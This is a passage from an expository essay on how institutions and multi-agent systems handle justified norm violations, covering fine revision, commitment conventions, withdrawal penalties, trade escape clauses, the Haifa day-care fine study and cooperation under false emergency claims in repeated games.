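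Their example of a relaxation concerns a road 10 km long, on which no car should spend more than 35 minutes. The speed limit is 15 km/h, with a fine of €10,000. At that speed the journey takes 40 minutes, so every driver who obeys the norm defeats the objective. The institution could relax the norm in several ways:

- It could raise the limit to 20 km/h, which cuts the journey to 30 minutes.
- It could apply the limit only to the first half of the road. Drivers would then need to average at least 20 km/h on the second half.
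- It could apply the limit only in heavy traffic. This solves the problem at other times, but drivers who obey the limit in heavy traffic still take 40 minutes.

The institution could also keep the limit and reduce the fine to €5, so that more drivers break the limit. Dell'Anna and colleagues treat the effect as similar, but this solution is worse because law-abiding drivers would still arrive late and everyone would learn that the institution does not intend its norm to be followed.

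Software could in principle find a better norm from records of good and bad outcomes, but *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) proves that both creating a norm from such records and revising one as little as possible are NP-complete. No known method solves every large problem of this kind in a practical amount of time. The paper proposes looking for faster approximate methods and for norms that misclassify a few cases.

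### Adjusting fines while the system runs

Adjusting a fine is a simpler task for software, because the program only has to choose a number. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, in *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, developed a program that does this while the agents are active. It works in a loop:

1. It records whether agents obey each norm and whether the system meets its objectives, separately for each context, such as heavy or light traffic.
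2. It uses these records to train a Bayesian network, a model of how the probability of one event depends on others.
3. If the probability of meeting the objectives is high enough, it keeps the current fines.
4. Otherwise, it picks the context in which failure is most likely. For each norm, it estimates whether there should be more violations or fewer.
5. It searches for the closest untried set of fines that should change violations in this way. If it finds none, it tries a new set at random.

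In its simplest form, step 4 compares how likely the system is to meet its objectives in a given context when a norm is obeyed and when it is violated. The program tries to reduce violations of the norm if success is more likely when it is obeyed, and to increase them if success is less likely. Five other strategies refine this comparison. The most elaborate considers all the norms together and estimates how much the violation rate of each should change.

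To predict the effect of a fine, the program needs data on how much agents will pay. In a simulation of a circular two-lane road, one norm set a speed limit and another set a minimum distance between cars. With equal numbers of four types of car, every car has a reason to break a norm if the fine is 0. Half have a reason if it is 1, a quarter if it is 2, and none if it is 3. These figures are upper limits on how many cars break a norm, since a car willing to pay the fine for speeding may be stuck in traffic.

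The objectives were to keep journeys reasonably short and to limit the number of stationary cars. The researchers ran 12 experiments, combining four versions of the norms with three populations. Each experiment had two contexts, light traffic with an obstacle and heavy traffic without one. Each of two norms had four possible fines, which made 16 combinations per context and 256 for both contexts together. The researchers started every strategy from each of these configurations and counted the revisions it needed to reach a good one.

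In the hardest experiment, only 3 of the 256 configurations were good enough. The most elaborate strategy needed about 12 revisions on average, and the others needed between 21 and 52. A search in random order would find one of the three after about 64 attempts on average, a quarter of the total, so the most elaborate strategy is about five times as fast as chance. The paper states that random search would have to explore 98.8% of the configurations on average, but that figure is the share of configurations that fail. In an easy experiment with 84 good configurations, the most elaborate strategy needed about two revisions and the simplest about one.

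These results show that a program can tune fines quickly under favourable conditions. The program had perfect information about violations and an accurate estimate of what agents would pay. There were only two norms, and the agents' preferences never changed. More importantly for justified violations, none of the simulated cars had an emergency. They broke norms because they preferred speed or short distances and could afford the fine.

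Unlike a waiver, which excuses agents with a good reason, a lower fine lets any agent violate the norm if it is willing to pay. An institution using this program would do well to handle justified violations separately and adjust the fines only for the rest. Otherwise, a few reckless drivers could lead the program to raise the fine for everyone, including a taxi in a real emergency that the institution failed to verify.

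### When norms change too often

Every revision also makes the norms harder to learn. *Norm violation in online communities* (2020) points out that when norms change while a system is running, agents need to learn the new ones from how others behave. But others' past behaviour reflects the old norms, and some of their current behaviour violates the new ones.

*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) shows how this can mislead an observer. Its basic method discards a possible obligation after a single observed violation, so it is accurate only if nobody breaks the norms. A more tolerant version keeps a possible norm if the ratio of compliant acts to violations is above a threshold, but this makes the observer slower to notice when a norm changes. Suppose the observer requires more than four compliant acts for every violation and has seen 100 compliant acts under an old norm. It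 will keep believing in that norm until it has seen 25 violations. If the institution changes the norm again before then, the observer may never learn the version in between.

Publishing each change would solve much of this problem for agents that can read the norms. But Kampik and colleagues note that a norm may change while an agent is halfway through a plan that complied when it began. The agent then needs a new plan or a way to check whether the old one is still acceptable. Kampik and colleagues also warn that norms could swing back and forth, and that a system made up mainly of software agents might change its norms faster than the people in charge could evaluate the changes.

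An institution could reduce these problems by setting a minimum time between revisions and announcing each one before it takes effect. A bad norm would then stay in force longer, but the institution could still grant waivers to agents with good reasons to break it.

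## Exits agreed in advance: permission, notice and penalties

An institution grants a waiver after a violation, once it has heard the agent's reason. It can also agree with agents beforehand on how they may leave an obligation, without listing the events that might make them want to. An agent might have to ask permission, notify others or pay a set sum. An agent that follows the agreed procedure is released from the obligation, so it commits no violation.

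### Asking permission first

An agent that thinks it has found an exception can describe the situation to the institution and wait for an answer. This helps most when the agent is poor at recognising exceptions. In the earlier numerical model, the less accurate agent made a net loss because it mistook about 50 ordinary cases for exceptions while recognising 8 true ones. If it asks permission each time and the institution always answers correctly, it commits only the 8 justified violations and gains 760. It makes about 58 requests, so asking is worthwhile if each request reduces that gain by less than about 13 on average.

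The average is misleading, though, because delay usually does the most harm in the true exceptions. Waiting for a refusal does little harm when a taxi's passenger is late for a film, but permission may come too late when the passenger is dying.

The institution may also be slow to answer. Jennings (1993), in *Commitments and conventions*, explains why designers of multi-agent systems avoid putting one agent in charge of all the others. Messages to and from the controller would overwhelm the communication channels, and if the controller failed, the other agents could not work. An office that only grants permissions has less to do, but a flood or a power cut could make hundreds of agents request permission at once and might also cut off the office.

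The institution therefore has to decide what an agent may do if its request gets no answer. If it treats silence as refusal, a broken connection will block even a justified violation, as the bollards at the park do. Treating silence as permission lets an agent with a weak case wait until the office is busy before it asks.

### Conventions for dropping a commitment

Agents that share work can often drop a task without asking permission if they all know when a task may be dropped and who will be told. In Jennings's terms, a commitment is a pledge to do something, and a convention is a general policy for when an agent should reconsider a commitment and what it must then do.

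One of his sample conventions gives three grounds for dropping a commitment: the agent has achieved the goal, it can no longer achieve it, or the reason for pursuing it no longer holds. These grounds apply whatever event brought them about, including one that nobody foresaw. For example, a robot searching a building for a missing man should stop when it learns that he is safe at home, even if nobody expected him to leave by a back door.

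Whether the agent must tell another agent depends on how much that agent relies on it. Jennings calls a dependency strong if the other agent's task cannot succeed without the first agent's help, and weak if the help would only make the task go better. Suppose a robot finds that it cannot clear a blocked corridor. Under the sample convention, it must tell a medical robot that can reach its patient only through that corridor. It tells a robot that would have used the corridor as a short cut only if the communication channels have spare capacity.

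A team with a joint goal needs a stricter convention. A member whose commitment changes must tell all the others, who then check whether the goal is still achievable. Otherwise they may continue work that can no longer succeed. In a more elaborate version, when a plan fails, the members first look for another plan they can carry out together, then for one that needs a different team, and abandon the goal only if they find neither.

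Reconsidering commitments also takes time away from work. Jennings cites experiments by Kinny and Georgeff in which agents that never reconsidered their plans outperformed agents that sometimes reconsidered them, and the most cautious agents did worst. He adds that a sophisticated convention is worth much more when conditions change quickly and unpredictably. An agent that constantly checks for exceptions can therefore do worse than one that rarely checks, even if every check is honest.

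Giving notice limits the damage but does not repair it. If one agent drops a task, another may have to take it over and delay its own work, which can then delay other agents. A convention also does not necessarily prevent selfish withdrawals. In one of Jennings's examples, an agent that has promised to play cricket hears that a new garage will give its first customer a Ferrari. The agent may well reconsider, and its withdrawal would leave the team one player short even if it gave notice.

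### Paying to withdraw

Agents that work for different owners need some protection against partners that leave for a better offer. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, propose a contract that sets a price for the work and a withdrawal penalty for each side. Either party can leave at any time by paying its penalty to the other, so larger penalties make the contract more binding.

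The alternative to a set penalty is a contract that says what happens in each possible event. Sandholm and Lesser object that such a contract would be incomplete for the usual reasons. With a set penalty, an agent does not have to give a reason for leaving, so nobody has to check one.

Suppose a buyer agrees to pay a contractor 10 for a task that is worth 12 to her. The contractor expects the task to cost 6, so the buyer stands to gain 2 and the contractor 4. Then the contractor's cost rises to 25. Performing the task would now cause a combined loss of 13, because it would cost 25 and is worth only 12 to the buyer.

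A contractor whose cost is c ends up with 10 − c if it performs and loses the penalty if it withdraws, so it withdraws if c is greater than 10 plus the penalty. The table shows the results for three penalties.

| Penalty | Contractor withdraws if its cost exceeds | What it does at a cost of 25 | Contractor's result | Buyer's result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Withdraws | 0 | 0 | 0 |
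| 2 | 12 | Withdraws | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 | 30 | Performs | −15 | 2 | −13 |

A penalty of 2 covers the buyer's lost gain if the contractor withdraws, so the buyer is equally well off either way. The contractor then withdraws exactly when the task would cost more than it is worth to the buyer, which lawyers and economists call efficient breach. With no penalty, the contractor would also withdraw if the task cost 11, even though completing it would still create a gain of 1. With a penalty of 20, it would complete the task at a loss of 15 to avoid paying the penalty.

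Defenders of the higher penalty can reply that the parties would renegotiate. If the contractor paid the buyer between 2 and 15 for a release, both would be better off than if the contractor performed. But they would have to reach each other and agree in time, and the buyer could hold out for nearly 15. A penalty of 2 releases the contractor without a negotiation.

The right penalty is hard to set if only the buyer knows what the task is worth to her. If it is worth 12 but she says 20, the parties might set the penalty at 10. The contractor would then perform even at a cost of 15, to earn the payment and avoid the penalty, although the work would cost 3 more than it is worth.

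### Waiting for the other side to withdraw

In this example, only the contractor's circumstances change, so it can compare its loss from performing with the penalty. The decision is harder if both sides may want to leave. In Sandholm and Lesser's main model, the parties sign when they know only how likely various outside offers are. Later, each learns its own best offer but not the other's, and decides whether to withdraw. Each has a reason to wait, because if the other side withdraws, it is released from the contract without paying a penalty.

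In one of Sandholm and Lesser's examples, the contract price is 52.50. The buyer might find another supplier at any price from 0 to 100, and the supplier another buyer at any price from 0 to 110, with every price in each range equally likely. On average, the buyer would pay 50 elsewhere and the supplier would earn 55, so no binding contract suits both. They set the penalties for leaving at 26.25 for the buyer and 30 for the supplier. If each side ignored what the other might do, the buyer would leave for any price below 26.25 and the supplier for any price above 82.50.

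Suppose both must announce their decisions at the same moment, and both pay if both withdraw. The buyer has found a price of 23, which would save it 29.50, more than its penalty. But there is an 18% chance that the supplier will withdraw anyway, and then the buyer could take the cheaper offer without paying a penalty. Withdrawing makes a difference only in the other 82% of cases, so it saves about 24.20 on average, which is less than 26.25. The buyer therefore stays. In general, it withdraws only if

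(1 − q)(52.50 − a) > 26.25

where a is the price it has found and q is the probability that the supplier withdraws.

The supplier reasons in the same way, so each side's decision depends on the other's. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own rule, the buyer leaves for a price below 20.50 and the supplier for one above 90.24. Some contracts therefore survive even though the two would be better off in total if one left. Both still gain from signing, as the buyer's average cost falls from 50 to about 44.94 and the supplier's average income rises from 55 to about 59.81.

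Sandholm and Lesser prove that contracts that let either party leave for a penalty can do at least as well as binding ones whenever outside offers have a limit, since the parties can set the penalties so high that nobody leaves. The proof assumes that both sides know the true odds and care only about average results. If the supplier misjudges the buyer's prospects, it may withdraw at the wrong times and harm both parties. The advantage can also disappear if the supplier has to turn down a firm offer to sign and has little to fall back on when the buyer leaves.

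The party that must announce its decision first is more reluctant to withdraw, because withdrawing gives up the chance that the other party will pay to leave. Without a trusted go-between, each side would want to answer last. Sandholm and Lesser solve this by having the parties exchange encrypted decisions and send the keys only after both messages have arrived.

When many contracts are linked, one withdrawal can make another profitable, and agents may endlessly cancel deals and sign equivalent ones. Sandholm and Lesser recommend penalties that rise over time, which let agents withdraw early but make late withdrawals expensive. They report that Mitsubishi has used such contracts in an electronic market for recycling construction waste in Japan.

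### Escape clauses in trade agreements

Governments use a similar device in agreements to lower trade barriers. An escape clause lets a country temporarily suspend a concession without violating or leaving the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, argue that governments want such clauses because they cannot foresee how strongly domestic firms will press for protection. A sudden fall in import prices, for example, might make it politically impossible to keep a promise of low tariffs.

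Under GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization, a country that used the escape clause had to negotiate compensation with the exporters it harmed or face equivalent retaliation. Rosendorff and Milner argue that some penalty of this kind is essential. Without one, governments would use the clause all the time and the agreement would achieve little. If the penalty were too high, a government under severe pressure would abandon the agreement altogether. With a moderate penalty, a government uses the clause only when the pressure is heavy, then returns to cooperation with its reputation intact.

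The cost also removes the need to investigate the government's reasons. Foreign governments know little about one another's domestic politics, but they can see whether a country is willing to pay. Paying shows only that escape is valuable to the politicians in power. A strong lobby can make protection worth the cost to them even if it harms most of the country's citizens, and an impartial observer would not accept that as a justification for breaking the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner argue that tolerating such episodes keeps the agreement from collapsing. It may also make the agreement easier to reach, because governments bargain less fiercely over terms that they can later suspend. Their model has two identical countries, so its results offer little guidance on bargains between a large economy and a small one.

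An escape clause is less effective if there is another way out with a smaller penalty. Trade agreements also let countries impose duties on imports they accuse foreign firms of selling at unfairly low prices. A country that does this avoids paying the compensation that the escape clause requires, and Rosendorff and Milner cite other researchers who call such measures a poor man's escape clause. An institution that penalizes agents for withdrawing but waives the penalty if they blame someone else should expect many accusations.

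Rosendorff and Milner note that some arms control agreements, such as the SALT agreements on nuclear weapons, have no escape clause. One plausible reason is that a country can compensate its partner for a temporary tariff much more easily than for a temporary military advantage.

### When parents treat a fine as a fee

A penalty can also change how people understand the obligation. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock. If they were late, a teacher had to stay behind. The researchers counted late arrivals for four weeks. Six centres, chosen at random, then introduced a fine of 10 shekels (less than $3) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. They dropped the fine after twelve weeks. The average numbers of late arrivals per centre each week were:

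| | Weeks 1–4 (before the fine) | Weeks 5–16 (during the fine) | Weeks 17–20 (after the fine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The fine roughly doubled late arrivals, and they stayed high after the centres removed it. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and conclude that their data cannot rule out either. One is that parents learned how the centre would respond to lateness. Their contract did not specify what would happen if they were late, so they may have feared that their child would lose the place if they were late repeatedly. The fine led them to believe that 10 shekels was the worst they had to expect, and removing it did not bring back the fear. The other explanation is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they should not abuse, and came to see it as a service they could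 buy.

The remedy depends on the explanation. If parents stopped fearing a consequence worse than the fine, the centre can announce that it will exclude families who are often late. If they stopped feeling guilty, the centre has to explain that the fine does not make lateness acceptable.

*La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) describes how the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began in 2013 to fine parents who arrived late at its 32 after-school centres. Parents helped to design the scheme, and the town stressed the trouble that lateness caused staff rather than its financial cost. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Late arrivals fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. Because the town introduced all these measures together, it is impossible to tell from these figures which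 of them worked.

*Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2020) adapted the Haifa study into surveys that asked people recruited online how they would respond in a described situation. In the surveys, fines reduced lateness, did little to weaken people's sense of obligation, and stopped having an effect once they ended. Metcalf and colleagues recognise that people may behave differently when a real child is waiting, so the surveys do not refute the Haifa result. Together with the French case, they suggest that whether the Haifa fine backfired depended on the circumstances, probably including its small size and the absence of any further threat. Gneezy and Rustichini themselves expect a large enough fine to reduce lateness.

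An artificial agent may not need a change of attitude to treat a fine as a fee. The earthquake planner, for example, treats every sanction that way from the start.

### Who can pay, and who bears the harm

A fixed penalty is the same whatever an agent's reason for leaving. The institution does not have to check reasons, but a rich agent can leave on a whim while a poor one with an emergency may have to stay. The injustice is limited in a contract where the penalty fully compensates the other party, since she loses nothing even if the reason was frivolous. It is more serious when the obligation protects the public, as when a car owner speeds because he can afford the fines.

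Scaling the penalty to income, as Asnières-sur-Seine did, makes it harder for the rich to buy their way out. Scaling is harder to apply to software agents, because an owner could run them through a company with almost no income. An agent with a good reason to break the rule would also still have to pay, so scaling helps it less than a waiver would.

Even a penalty that compensates the other party can fail to account for harm to third parties. Suppose the contractor's task is to clear a drain, and a neighbour's cellar will suffer damage of 30 if nobody clears it. If the work would cost the contractor 25, he pays the buyer 2 and withdraws. This saves the two of them 13 in total but costs the neighbour 30. If the penalty were 32, the contractor would withdraw only if the cost exceeded 42, which is what the task is worth to the buyer and the neighbour together. The neighbour should receive 30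 of the 32, because a buyer who kept it all would profit from the contractor's failure. The buyer and the contractor have little reason to write such a term, so the institution would have to require it.

Some duties should have no exit price, because money cannot repair the harm and the people at risk never agreed to the exchange. A railway, for example, should not let maintenance crews pay to work on a track before the controller has cleared it. Penalizing the breach of one duty can also unintentionally weaken another. At Brandizzo, the financial penalties for late work gave crews a reason to start before they had clearance.

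Breaking a duty can be justified even when the duty has no exit price. A driver who breaks through a closed level crossing to escape a forest fire may deserve a waiver, but she has to defend her reason, and a driver who is merely in a hurry cannot pay for the right to break through.

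## Whether cooperation survives when exceptions are allowed

A driver who cannot buy the right to break through a level crossing can still claim she was escaping a fire. If everyone who gives such a reason goes unpunished, anyone who wants to break the rule gains by giving one. An institution can investigate these claims, but agents without one have to protect themselves, mostly by refusing to cooperate with partners they no longer trust.

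### False emergencies in a repeated game

Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma many times, with the same payoffs as before (each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0). In every round, each player has a 5% chance of an emergency that forces it to defect. At least one player has an emergency in 9.75% of rounds (1 − 0.95²). If neither player forgives a defection, cooperation lasts about 10 rounds on average (1/0.0975), even though nobody has cheated.

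When players give the next round 0.9 times the weight of the present one, the unforgiving players can each expect a total of about 20.4. If they excused real emergencies and never lied, they could expect about 29.5. Players who never cooperate get 10.

Excusing every claimed emergency would not bring this gain, because a player who invents an emergency gets 5 instead of 3. If both players invent one in every round, they go back to getting 1 each.

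Now suppose that a player checks each claim with probability v and never cooperates again after finding a lie. A false claim gains 2 at once. If the partner discovers it, the liar gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round, a loss worth 2d/(1 − d). Honesty pays when

v × 2d/(1 − d) ≥ 2, which is equivalent to v ≥ (1 − d)/d.

| Weight on the next round (d) | Share of claims to check (v) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 |
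| 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |

Patient players therefore need to check only about one claim in nine. If d is below 0.5, even checking every claim is not enough, because the liar cares too little about losing the partner.

The formula assumes that checks are free and always reveal the truth, and it ignores later emergencies. With a 5% chance of an emergency per round, including later ones raises the threshold for d = 0.9 only from 0.1111 to 0.1113. Unreliable checks have a larger effect. If a check exposes a lie only half the time, the players must check twice as many claims. If checks mistake one honest claim in ten for a lie, an innocent player will eventually lose its partner. With 11% of claims checked, this takes about 900 rounds on average, compared with 10 when the players forgive no violations.

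Players can also watch how often a partner claims an emergency. Over 100 rounds, an honest player with a 5% risk of an emergency each round makes about five claims and has less than a 1% chance of making twelve or more. Counting claims can expose a partner who lies constantly, but not one who adds a few false claims to the real ones. Players also need to know how often emergencies normally happen.

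People may check very little when the stakes are small. In 1978, Ellen Langer and colleagues reported an experiment in which someone asked to go ahead of others at a photocopier, sometimes claiming to be in a rush, which nobody verified. For five pages, 60% of people agreed when they heard no reason, 94% when the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93% when the person gave an empty reason, that they had to make copies. For twenty pages, 42% agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush, but the empty reason was no better than none (24% each).

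### Forgiving without hearing a reason

Players can also limit the damage from emergencies without asking for explanations, but Tit-for-Tat, which copies the partner's last move, does this badly. After one emergency, two Tit-for-Tat players take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 per round instead of 3. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes this as a deadlock with no real hope of escape. If another emergency strikes the player whose turn it is to cooperate, both defect for good, because an emergency can force a player to defect but never to cooperate. When each player has a 5% risk of an emergency per round, permanent defection begins after about 30 rounds on average.

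Generous Tit-for-Tat cooperates after the partner cooperates. After a defection it still cooperates with some probability g, and otherwise defects. The player needs to observe only the partner's last move, but g must not be too high. A partner who defects once and then returns to cooperation gains 2 immediately and loses 3 in the next round if the player retaliates. With d = 0.9, a single defection does not pay if

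0.9 × 3 × (1 − g) ≥ 2,

so g can be at most about 0.26. At g = 0.25, an isolated emergency leads to three retaliatory defections on average before both players cooperate again.

*The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) proves that two players using suitable generous strategies always return to mutual cooperation, which neither Tit-for-Tat nor permanent retaliation guarantees. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) studies populations in which successful strategies spread. Strategies that forgave defectors came to dominate, and in some conditions they outperformed the strategy of repeating a move that scored well and changing one that did not.

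A strategy can be too forgiving. Tit for Two Tats defects only after two defections in a row, so a partner can defect every other round without retaliation. That partner averages 4 points a round, more than it would get by always cooperating.

Contrite Tit-for-Tat repairs a breach by having the player who caused it accept one retaliation. Both players start in good standing, and the rules are:

- A player loses good standing by defecting, unless it was in good standing and its partner was not.
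- A player in bad standing regains good standing by cooperating.
- A player defects only if it is in good standing and its partner is not. Otherwise it cooperates.

If Anna defects in round 5 because of an emergency, she loses her good standing. In round 6 she cooperates while Ben defects, which the rules allow him to do without judging whether her emergency was real. Anna is then in good standing again, so both cooperate in round 7. Each receives a total of 5 in rounds 5 and 6, instead of 6. Ben's defection compensates him for Anna's. It also removes her incentive to invent an emergency if d is above two-thirds, because she would gain 2 by lying and lose 3 a round later.

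However, both players must agree about what happened. Suppose Ben mistakenly believes that Anna defected in round 5, so he retaliates in round 6. Anna regards this as unprovoked and retaliates in round 7. Ben regards that as unprovoked too, and they take turns defecting as Tit-for-Tat players do. Generous Tit-for-Tat recovers from such a misunderstanding because it sometimes forgives for no reason.

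Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod (1995) compared generosity and contrition when players sometimes carried out the wrong move. Generosity worked very well against players who had not adapted to such errors, but contrition restored cooperation faster and without the risk of exploitation against players who had.

The following table compares the responses to one isolated, genuine emergency:

| Rule | Defections that follow | What the players need to observe |
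|---|---|---|
| Never forgive | Permanent defection | Each other's moves |
| Tit-for-Tat | Alternating defections until another emergency | The partner's last move |
| Generous Tit-for-Tat, g = 0.25 | Three on average | The partner's last move |
| Contrite Tit-for-Tat | One | Both players' moves, and who was in good standing |
| Excuse claims and check some | None | The claim, and the truth of those checked |

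Excusing violations when an agent claims an emergency wastes the least, but only works if someone can check the claim. Contrition, in which the violator accepts retaliation, is a good substitute when reasons are private and actions are public. However, it penalizes even an honest agent for its emergency, so the retaliation must be mild enough for the agent to withstand. A clinic that ran out of medicine in an emergency should not have its next delivery withheld as compensation.

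### Refusing to help a cheat

In a large group, an agent may never meet the same partner twice, so it has to rely on reputation. Researchers call this indirect reciprocity. An agent gives up something to help another, and third parties later help that agent because of its record.

The simplest way to keep records is to raise an agent's score when it helps and lower it when it refuses. This also punishes agents for refusing to help cheats. If Anna turns away a known cheat, her score falls. Ben may then refuse to help her because of her low score, and his score falls too.

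The standing rule, which goes back to the economist Robert Sugden, allows for the first refusal:

| What the agent does | Other party in good standing | Other party in bad standing |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | Has good standing | Has good standing |
| Refuses | Has bad standing | Keeps its previous standing |

Anna's refusal no longer harms her reputation, so Ben has no reason to turn her away. Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd showed in 2003 that once agents make mistakes, cooperation based on standing can be stable, but cooperation based on simple scores is not.

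Judging by standing requires more information than judging by scores. Observers who use scores only need to see whether Anna helped, while those who use standing must also know the other party's standing at that moment, which depends on whom that party had refused before, and so on. This may be too much for people to track. In an experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2001), one player in each group was told to always refuse. The other players' choices fitted simple scoring better than standing.

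Software can keep longer records, but it cannot prevent observers from seeing different things. If Carla missed the cheat's earlier offence, she thinks Anna refused someone in good standing. She then refuses Anna, and observers who trust Anna will lower Carla's standing. Christian Hilbe and colleagues (2018) studied eight rules of this general kind, all of which support cooperation when everyone shares the same records. When observers formed private opinions and sometimes misperceived what happened, most of the rules became unstable. A shared public record would help, though an agent could then profit by adding false accusations to it.

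The standing rule also excuses a refusal only when the other party has a bad record. An agent that refused because of its own emergency would still lose its standing. If the rule excused emergencies too, observers would have to find out whether the agent was able to help, and agents would then benefit from falsely claiming that they were not.

### Punishing those who do not punish

Unlike refusing to help an offender, actively punishing one usually leaves the punisher worse off, so each agent would prefer to leave the job to someone else. Warnakulasuriya (2025) notes in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* that norms can collapse when too few agents punish violations. In 1986, Axelrod proposed metanorms as a remedy, which require agents to punish anyone who sees a violation and does not punish it.

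Axelrod simulated 20 agents, each with a level of boldness and a level of vengefulness. In each generation an agent had four chances to defect. For each chance, the program randomly set the probability that any given other agent would see the defection, and the agent defected if its boldness exceeded that probability. Defecting raised its payoff by 3 and lowered every other agent's by 1. A witness punished with a probability equal to its vengefulness, which lowered the offender's payoff by 9 and its own by 2. The program then copied successful agents, removed unsuccessful ones and made occasional random changes.

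In Axelrod's simulation, only one of five runs without a metanorm ended with low boldness and high vengefulness, which he counted as a partly established norm. He then added a metanorm, which let agents punish witnesses who had failed to punish a defection. As with punishing defectors, the punished agent lost 9 points and the punisher lost 2. With the metanorm, the norm became established in all five runs.

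These runs lasted only 100 generations. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) ran the model 1,000 times for a million generations each, and the norm usually collapsed. Once nearly everyone complies, the few remaining defections are hard to see, so a witness who ignores one is unlikely to be punished. Vengefulness declines, and eventually a bold agent can defect safely. The norm collapsed much faster when they divided the payoff losses from this second-level punishment by ten. They consider the lower figures more realistic, since people may grumble at someone who arrives late for a meeting but seldom at colleagues who fail to complain about it.

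Raising the temptation to defect from 3 to 10 made the norm more secure. At the higher temptation, agents defected often enough that witnesses who failed to punish were also caught, which kept vengefulness high.

In *Establishing Norms with Metanorms in Distributed Computational Systems*, Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) found that a programming choice caused some of the collapse. When every agent had the same score, the earlier program duplicated them all and then removed some at random, so vengefulness could drop by chance. After they changed this step, 12.8% of 1,000 long runs ended in collapse, compared with nearly 70% in the earlier study.

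Mahmoud and colleagues also questioned Axelrod's assumption that an agent could punish a passive witness without having seen the original defection. They first replaced the copying and removal of agents with a rule by which poor performers adopted the strategy of an above-average agent. This sustained the norm in every run of a million steps. But when agents could punish a passive witness only if they had seen the defection themselves, the norm collapsed in every run.

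Changing how agents learned solved the problem. Each agent kept separate totals of its gains and losses from defecting, from punishing and from failing to punish. If its overall score was below average, it usually raised or lowered its boldness and vengefulness by one-seventh, depending on these totals. The norm then survived every run, even with the restriction on what agents could see, because one lenient agent could no longer cause others to abandon punishment all at once.

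Researchers still disagree about when metanorms work. *The evolution of metanorms* reports a replication that generally supports Axelrod, and finds that agents need not be as willing to punish passive witnesses as they are to punish offenders. Galan and Izquierdo think the norm is unlikely to last unless agents' willingness to punish witnesses is strongly linked to their willingness to punish offenders.

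None of these simulated agents ever had a good reason to defect, which limits what the results imply about exceptions. Exceptions make metanorms harder to apply, because a witness who accepts a good reason behaves exactly like one who declines to punish to protect their own payoff. If the group punishes both, witnesses will stop accepting good reasons, but if it accepts "I believed her" as an answer, every witness can use it to avoid punishing. The group therefore has to check whether the witness had grounds for believing the offender, as well as whether the offender's story is true. Cooperation collapsed when agents had to see the defection themselves, which suggests that such demands for information can destroy it, although the learning agents kept cooperating under that requirement.

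### Agents that explain themselves

*Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2018) simulates software agents that have good reasons to break norms. The agents decide whether a person's phone should ring. Some norms require them to ignore calls in a library or a meeting and to answer them at home, at a party or in an emergency room. Others require them to answer urgent calls from anyone and casual calls from everyone except strangers. These norms conflict when a relative makes an urgent call during a meeting.

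After each call, the caller and the people nearby respond with approval or disapproval. The researchers compared three types of agent:

- **Fixed agents** follow the listed norms and toss a coin when they conflict.
- **Sanctioning agents** also learn from the reactions they receive, but judge others by the listed norms.
- **Context-revealing agents** tell people nearby who called and how urgent the call was, and tell the caller where they were. Those who hear this consider what they would have done in the same position, and respond accordingly.

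The researchers ran societies of 250 or 1,000 agents for 3,000 steps and measured social cohesion, the proportion of agents who regarded the actions they observed as complying with the norms. When agents gave equal weight to everyone affected by a call, cohesion was about 52% for fixed agents, 61–64% for sanctioning agents and 82–83% for context-revealing agents. Results were nearly the same with selfish agents. With considerate agents, who cared more about their neighbours than themselves, the advantage of revealing context was smaller (48% against 41%) because these agents ignored calls they should have answered.

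The context-revealing agents also served people's goals far better, scoring about 2.2 compared with 1.2 for sanctioning agents. This comparison is less reliable because the payoffs differed between agent types. For the first two types, answering a call in a library always cost a neighbour 1 point. For context-revealing agents, the neighbour gained 1 point if the explanation persuaded her that answering was right. Part of the improvement therefore follows from the assumption that people do not mind a disturbance they consider justified.

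More importantly, the agents always revealed the context and never lied about it. A library visitor who wants to chat could say that every call is urgent and from her family, and the people at the next table could not check because they cannot hear the caller. Ajmeri and colleagues leave deception to future work, where their interest is in white lies, such as a father saying that his son is in hospital when the son is in drug rehabilitation. Their results are good evidence that truthful explanations help a group learn where a norm's limits are, but we cannot tell from them whether the benefit would survive once agents discovered that explanations prevent disapproval. The repeated game suggests that it could, if neighbours sometimes found out the truth and remembered who had lied.

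### Whether visible violations spread

An exception can also weaken a norm if other people copy it. In *The Spreading of Disorder* (2008), Kees Keizer and colleagues reported field experiments in the Dutch city of Groningen. In one, they hung flyers on bicycles parked in an alley with a sign forbidding graffiti. When the wall was clean, 33% of the cyclists threw the flyer on the ground or hung it on another bicycle, compared with 69% when there was graffiti on the wall.

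In a second experiment, notices on a fence forbade people to lock bicycles to it or to use a gap in it as a short cut. When the bicycles stood a metre away, 27% of people went through the gap, compared with 82% when the bicycles were locked to the fence. In a third experiment, an envelope visibly containing a five-euro note stuck out of a mailbox. Of the people who passed, 13% stole it when the mailbox was clean, 27% when it had graffiti on it and 25% when there was litter around it.

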